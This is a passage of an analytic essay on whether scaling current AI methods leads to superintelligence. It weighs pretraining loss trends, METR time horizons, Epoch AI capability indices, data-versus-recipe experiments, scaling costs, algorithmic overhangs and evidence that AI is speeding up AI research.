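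gw's account also changes what the flat years mean. If OpenAI didn't manage to pretrain on a larger scale between 2023 and 2025, the small fall in loss over those years isn't evidence that larger runs would have failed. It also implies that the fast decline should end once the accumulated improvements run out, whereas a lasting speed-up in research would keep it going. OpenAI's latest internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes, so the decline had apparently not ended by November. Cotra and Denain left that model out of their fit.

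The change of pace could also be partly a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. According to Mowshowitz, the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, each would contain about 5% more to predict. That would add 0.045 to a loss of 0.9, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. The early years would then look too flat, but the new tokens couldn't have caused the steep fall in 2026, because they were introduced two years earlier.

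Ord has also objected that newer models train with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov tested this on 19 open models, using a measure that doesn't depend on how a model divides text. Losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's main result changed little with the choice of material. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, though OpenAI may train its models differently.

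Anthropic's figures partly check OpenAI's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gives Anthropic's loss curve from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan was the lead researcher on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief scientist. The November model had a much lower loss and a markedly higher ability score than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Because each company uses its own code for the test, one can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Still, a quirk in OpenAI's test, or delays at OpenAI, wouldn't explain a sharp fall in loss at Anthropic.

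None of this directly addresses lsusr's objection, because held-out loss is a form of historical validation. The test code already existed and came from the same sort of work as the training data. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an idea with no close precedent, and a model assigns each of those tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000. Predicting all of them perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.0007. OpenAI's models could therefore have made all their progress in 2026 without improving on such tokens.

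### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people took to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

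METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase per year. It added that they might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for that. Its update in early 2026 confirmed the faster pace. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons among recent models were doubling about every 3.5 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year.

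Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to about 7 hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours. METR had moved to new, harder tasks by then, so the 2025 and 2026 figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change of tasks is unlikely to account for the whole difference between 7 and 27 hours.

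This is good evidence that ability has increased rapidly, but weaker evidence about the cause. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which dates from around the release of GPT-5, suggests that the faster trend might come from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in compute. If developers use a thousandth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, they can increase it a hundredfold without greatly raising the total, but only once. The expected gain was less than a year of progress at the older rate. By November 2026 the lead over the older trend was already about 13 months, because the horizon had doubled almost five times in the 20 months since March 2025, which would have taken 33 months at the older rate.

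Epoch AI's index has to compare models that took different benchmarks. For a related mathematics index, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the results together yields estimates of the abilities and difficulties, so models that took different tests can share a scale. If a is 1 and ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Raising ability by one unit makes it 73%, and a second unit makes it 88%. The units have no natural meaning beyond this, and Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

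The best score on the main index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The faster trend also passed a modest forecasting test. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and it predicted a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 165 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month. The earlier trend would have predicted about 147.

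The report from April also tested whether progress had accelerated on other measures, by fitting several kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted the following six months. On the main index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, two straight lines described progress best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, so they aren't independent evidence of a general acceleration.

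A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such restricted conditions. The result is relevant to the small-data objection because five attempts provide very little feedback to learn from. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably. The test also differs from ordinary benchmarks in ways other than the number of attempts.

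### GPT-4o and o3

In 2024, pretraining loss seemed to explain nearly all of a language model's ability. Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on 12 datasets and found that loss predicted performance regardless of model size or the amount of training text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold that was the same for all of those tasks.

Those models had not gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's later models show the difference it made. The losses and Anthropic's scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post. Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index gives results close to Epoch AI's.

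| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code after pretraining, yet o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was a larger model with a clearly lower loss, but it scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. So better pretraining helped, but OpenAI's work after pretraining helped about twice as much.

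Several things changed after pretraining. The reasoning models went through more reinforcement learning, wrote out their reasoning and used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI notes that these changes arrived within a few months of each other, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Claude 3.7 was the first of the three that could reason at length, but Claude 3.6 had already gained three points without that ability.

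Among Ivanov's 19 open models, scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of that improvement (plausibly 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss.

Pachocki proposed that AI companies limit pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit if used alone, because it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), which reports on Kaplan's post, points out that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could make their losses look worse without making their models weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing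 a Z but could still be extremely capable.

The success of o3 counts against the narrow version of the scaling hypothesis but not the broad one, because the new ingredient, reinforcement learning, also improved with scale. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed scores on a mathematics contest rising steadily as the company multiplied the compute for this training.

### Better data or better models

Loss curves and index scores don't show how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and datasets from different years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. The earliest dataset had about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit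 users had linked to. The latest were far larger collections, filtered by programs trained to recognize text that improves models.

Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years. If a 2025 dataset helps even with a 2019 recipe, the newer recipe can't be the cause. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They didn't use loss because models trained on different text have different advantages on any one test text.

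At the largest scale tested, getting the same scores would have taken 12.0 times as much compute with the 2019 data instead of the newer data, and 3.7 times as much with the older recipe instead of the newer one. Adding the effect of the recipe to the effect of the data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent. Multiplied together, they come to about a 44-fold gain in compute efficiency over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

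This is the best evidence here for separating causes, because Patel and Han could vary the data and the recipe while holding compute fixed. Its weakness is that even the largest runs were small, using 10¹⁹ operations, about a two-millionth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that GPT-4 took. The benchmark scores were also noisy, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starts.

Patel and Han give a good reason not to assume that the same ratio holds for large models. Small networks have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large network may do better with a huge collection of mixed quality than with a small, heavily filtered one repeated dozens of times. They also think that compute savings understate the value of better recipes. Many inventions of those years mainly kept large runs from breaking down, by preventing numerical instabilities or saving memory. These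 inventions may show little benefit in runs too small to have those problems.

The experiment also measures savings in compute, and a recipe that needs 3.7 times less compute doesn't necessarily learn from 3.7 times fewer examples. It didn't test synthetic data either, which matters because filtering can improve a fixed stock of human text only so far. But the result fits Patel's earlier claim that progress has come mostly from training models on better data, rather than from making them learn as efficiently as people. It also weakens the narrow version of the scaling hypothesis, since a better dataset is a change to the recipe.

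### The price of lower loss

Even if scaling works, it may cost too much. Ord makes this case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In the 2020 scaling laws, loss falls as compute to the power of -0.05:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}, \qquad \text{so halving } L \text{ takes } 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ times the compute}$$

In the published graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Both axes are logarithmic, which makes a very slow improvement look like a steady descent. Halving the loss takes roughly 2,000 times as much data if only the data grows, or roughly 8,000 times as many parameters if only the parameters grow.

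If a training run costs $100 million, one with a million times the compute would cost $100 trillion at the same price per operation, which is close to the world's annual economic output. Ord compares this kind of scaling to brute force, and says that in most fields people would take a need for exponentially growing resources as a sign that an approach was failing to scale.

The calculation is correct, but halving the total loss is an odd target because that loss includes the floor E, which no model can remove. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving only the part above the floor takes about 49 times the compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a million times. A small fall in total loss can also go with a large gain in ability, as GPT-4.5's ten-point lead over GPT-4o suggests.

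Ord himself gives several reasons why companies might keep paying. Training runs in 2020 cost very little compared with what a large company could afford, so spending had plenty of room to grow. A system able to do more than half of all human work would be worth an enormous sum. A model's value may also grow much faster than its technical scores, in which case each improvement could pay for the next until companies run short of electricity, chips or data.

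Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that they cut it threefold a year while training compute was growing fourfold. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year, so a millionfold increase in effective compute takes under six years, instead of ten from growth in training compute alone. Ord replies that such improvements reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve by the same factor but leave the curve as steep as before. That seems right for the kind of progress he describes, though future algorithms could change the steepness.

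OpenAI's recent fall in loss would have been hard to achieve with scale alone. By the 2020 exponent, cutting the loss by 0.156 from about 0.88 would take roughly 50 times the compute, and more if some of that loss is irreducible. The exponent comes from other text and much smaller models, so this estimate is rough. But unless OpenAI's compute grew that much in a year, far more than the usual fourfold, better data or methods must have contributed.

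Another worry is the cost of running models, since reasoning models use more compute on each answer. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this extra compute doesn't explain most of the recent gains. A commenter there suggests comparing how fast running costs double with how fast METR's time horizons double. If the horizon doubles while the cost per task rises by half, the model is getting cheaper per hour of human work it replaces.

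Like lsusr, Ord takes people as proof that a more efficient way to learn exists. He adds that AI abilities could jump if someone discovers it and runs it in the data centres built for today's methods.

### How much of the progress was scale?

A disclosure from Anthropic suggests that larger training runs account for less of recent progress than many people assumed. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

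That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, whereas fourfold growth each year for three years would have made it 64 times as large. Yet every Claude model from February to July 2026 in Epoch AI's data scored at least 152, compared with 126 for GPT-4. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, five times the compute removes only about a quarter of the loss that scaling can remove. Most of the improvement in these models must therefore have come from better data, better methods and reinforcement learning.

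This counts heavily against the narrow version as an account of how AI has progressed since GPT-4. A much larger run of the old recipe might also have worked, but nobody has paid for one large enough to find out. GPT-4.5 suggests that larger pretraining runs still bring gains, but reinforcement learning brought larger gains in o3.

Believers in scaling could reply that scale shouldn't be judged by a single training run, because companies also use compute to test new methods, filter or generate data, and let models practise. A method that does best in a small experiment may have been found only because a company had the compute to run thousands of them. This is a reasonable defence of the broad version of the scaling claim, but it treats compute as a resource for research, which is a weaker claim than saying that a known recipe only needs to be larger.

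The broad version has a good record. Gradient-trained networks have kept improving while the main source of progress changed twice, from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning after 2024, and then to a combination of reinforcement learning and renewed gains in pretraining in 2026. This contradicts any prediction made in 2021 that such networks would soon stop improving, but lsusr didn't make that prediction. None of the main measures tracks how many examples a model needs. METR uses tasks that skilled people have already completed, and most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index have known answers. Epoch AI's staff tasks are less tidy, but they also don't separate a lack of relevant examples from other difficulties.

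A more direct test would repeat Patel and Han's experiment with data efficiency as the outcome. Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, using recipes from different years, and count how many examples of an unfamiliar kind of task each model needs to reach a set score. If larger models needed steadily fewer examples, scale would be reducing the small-data problem. If only the newer recipes helped, that would favour a search for better algorithms.

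## Whether scaled models could find a better learning algorithm

Even if lsusr is right that superintelligence needs a learning algorithm nobody has invented yet, scaling today's methods could still lead there indirectly, by producing a model good enough at AI research to invent it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems.

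A model that needs a lot of data to learn could still invent an algorithm that needs very little. The idea would be circular if inventing the algorithm itself required learning from very little data, because the models lack that ability. But AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics after training on far more text than any mathematician could read. Whether they can also invent a better learning algorithm depends on how closely that research resembles mathematics.

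### Who would have been right

People invented calculators that multiply far better than people do, but that doesn't make brains good at multiplication. Likewise, if a scaled network discovered an alternative to gradient descent, and a system using it became superintelligent, lsusr would have been right that superintelligence needed a different algorithm, even though more data and compute had helped to find it.

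Believers in scaling could still say their forecast had been more useful, because anyone who concluded from the small-data objection that superintelligence was far off would have been badly surprised. lsusr didn't conclude that it was far off, though many readers might.

How much credit scaling deserves also depends on what the models contributed. If a person had the idea and the models only wrote the code, the discovery would be ordinary research with better tools. If it still relied on gradient descent, it would refute only the narrow version of the scaling hypothesis.

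### The overhang

An overhang is a state in which hardware and data already suffice and only the right algorithm is missing. lsusr's 2021 post argues that we may be in one. Transistors are already only a handful of atoms across, and lsusr sees no need for quantum computers because neurons don't perform quantum computations. As for data, there is more in computer-readable form than a person could process in a thousand lifetimes. (At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a thousand 80-year lifetimes come to a little under a trillion words, and the best models train on tens of trillions of tokens or more.)

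The argument for an abrupt jump also depends on the algorithm being simple. lsusr guesses that the flexible part of a rat's intelligence is simple. People differ little from chimpanzees genetically, and lsusr dates complex language to only about 50,000 years ago, so getting from an artificial rat to a human and beyond might take "just a few hacks". Companies could then run the result in data centres they had already built.

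The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of where such a jump would show. By that formula, an algorithm that needed a thousandth of the data would divide the penalty for limited data by about 12.5. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has a data penalty of 0.016, so its average loss would hardly change. But for a learner with 200 million tokens, the penalty would fall from 1.92 to 0.15. Both cases are far outside the range of data used to fit the formula, but they suggest that the biggest gains would come where data is scarce, and that a company that tracks only its models' average loss could miss them.

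There are three reasons to doubt the jump would be so sudden. A data-efficient algorithm might need much more compute per example, as the best Slowrun entries do. It also couldn't extract information that isn't in the data, so twelve monthly stock returns would remain nearly useless on their own. And the improvement might come in many small steps, as it has in Slowrun.

lsusr expects some warning too. The post proposes an automated search for architectures that need less data. Training every candidate at full size would cost too much, so the search would have to predict how each one's performance grows with resources. Those predictions should tell the engineers when they are getting close to superintelligence. (The predictor that lsusr wants here is essentially a scaling law.)

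Alternatively, lsusr allows that evolved priors may be very important, in which case general intelligence might take centuries. Researchers would have to reproduce a long list of things that evolution found by trial and error, rather than one simple algorithm. But centuries seems too long even then, because people wouldn't have to find every prior by hand. TabPFN acquired its procedure for reading tables through training, and automated researchers could test thousands of brain-like objectives. Finding priors this way would also make progress look abrupt, even without a simple algorithm.

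Larsen and colleagues describe another kind of overhang, in which companies discover better algorithms but don't use them, for example because they have agreed to limit their models. If a company broke the agreement, it could quickly catch up to roughly where the old trend would have taken it. A rival that stole the methods could speed up too. gw similarly explains OpenAI's sudden fall in loss as the result of improvements that had piled up unused. A sudden jump in ability therefore wouldn't show that anyone had found lsusr's missing algorithm.

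### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI expects that models may soon contribute a great deal to pretraining research. Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. According to the post, groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and further transformative abilities should appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. The forecast is weak, since Pachocki says only that the advances could "conceivably" come by then. An advance in pretraining could also be anything that lowers loss, including better data, and might not help with rare cases.

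The evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is fairly strong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

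Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. A company could raise its models' scores on that index through better data and more reinforcement learning without making the models better at learning from a few examples.

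A twofold speed-up in progress implies a much larger one for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that ability also depends on training compute, so algorithms alone would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

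$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

and the researchers' labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation depends on a simple model and the staff were estimating their own productivity. The formula also shows how experiments could hold back a search for new algorithms. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, a hundred times as much labour would make progress only ten times as fast.

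METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a smaller figure for a different comparison. In its controlled pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This is the benefit of a newer model over an older one, so the benefit over working without AI could be much larger. The task also had a clear goal and an automatic score.

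Models do worse when the goal is less clear. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Inventing a learning algorithm is more like designing a useful test than speeding up a program, because it also requires judging what is worth trying.

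Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam compared the length of the tasks that benchmark trends suggest models should complete 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. But Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March.

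Huxiu also reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining. That is a real contribution to research, but none of these findings includes an AI-discovered method for learning from much less data.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, so trying thousands of ideas and keeping the few that help would be enormously valuable. Patel recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away but now expects it by 2030.

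Patel's example is the transformer. The researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew that its main ingredient, attention, was useful. If other good algorithms also consist of known parts that nobody has combined, models trained on the whole literature should be good at finding them.

Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This reply is good if the better learning algorithm is a new combination of known ideas, but weaker if the algorithm needs a concept nobody has yet.

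Research on learning algorithms may also be a small-data problem. A company can afford only a few training runs at the largest scale, so it has little evidence about which methods work there. The value of ideas probably has a long tail too, since one idea like the transformer can matter more than thousands of minor improvements. A research team choosing what to try in its next large run is therefore in a somewhat similar position to lsusr's trading fund.

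A thousand eight-chip machines could, however, complete 96,000 small experiments a day at fifteen minutes each, and a program could score them all. Even if none of the 96,000 methods helped, the luckiest would look more than four standard deviations better than average. But repeating the best runs with fresh data would expose most such flukes.

It is harder to know whether a method that works in a small run will also work in a large one. Suppose the usual recipe's data penalty falls as D^(-0.24), while a new method's falls as D^(-0.30) but is 20% higher at 100 million tokens. A search that ranked methods by their scores at that size would reject the new method, even though it would overtake the usual recipe at about 2 billion tokens. At 10 trillion tokens, the new method's penalty would be 40% lower, which the usual recipe could match only with about eight times as much data. Testing at two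 sizes would help, because the gap would shrink from 20% at 100 million tokens to about 5% at a billion.

This wouldn't catch improvements that mainly keep large runs from breaking down. Better data is easier to search for. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could train models on different selections of data and see which does best. That might speed up progress a lot, but it wouldn't produce a new learning algorithm.

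Researchers can measure data efficiency automatically. They can remove a subject from the training data, as the storm experiment did with strong cyclones, and count how many examples of it the model then needs to reach a set score. They could search for a better algorithm using thousands of these artificial small-data problems, without waiting for a real crisis. This would still be a form of historical validation, but so was the natural selection that produced brains. The winning algorithm might be good only at the kinds of small-data problem that the researchers thought to include.

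### If scaling stalls

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2026 that the possible need for a new paradigm is little reason to expect a long delay. AI companies are content to scale while scaling works. If it stopped working, they could all start looking for a new paradigm at the same time, and they would probably find one if it existed.

OpenAI's reasoning models are a partial precedent, since they arrived while the company's pretraining loss barely changed. But OpenAI built them with reinforcement learning, an established technique, whereas lsusr's algorithm may require a new idea that more money wouldn't produce any sooner. The long search for a learning rule better than backpropagation suggests that such an idea could be hard to find.

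A sceptic in the comments on Alexander's post wanted believers to compare their forecasts with the many past predictions of technologies that never arrived on time, and to explain why AI forecasts wouldn't have the same blind spots. Another commenter replied that AI, unlike those technologies, has made steady, measurable progress, so the sceptics should explain why it would stop. This reply works for abilities that benchmarks measure, but researchers can't tell from rising benchmark scores how far they are from an algorithm they haven't found.

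Other commenters disputed whether AI could speed up the search without the missing ability. One thought that an AI that needed people to teach it each new task might automate 90% of intellectual work and still be unable to improve itself. Even so, if models did 90% of the research on learning algorithms almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would go ten times as fast, provided there was enough compute for the experiments. People might then, much sooner than they would have on their own, find the idea that the models couldn't.
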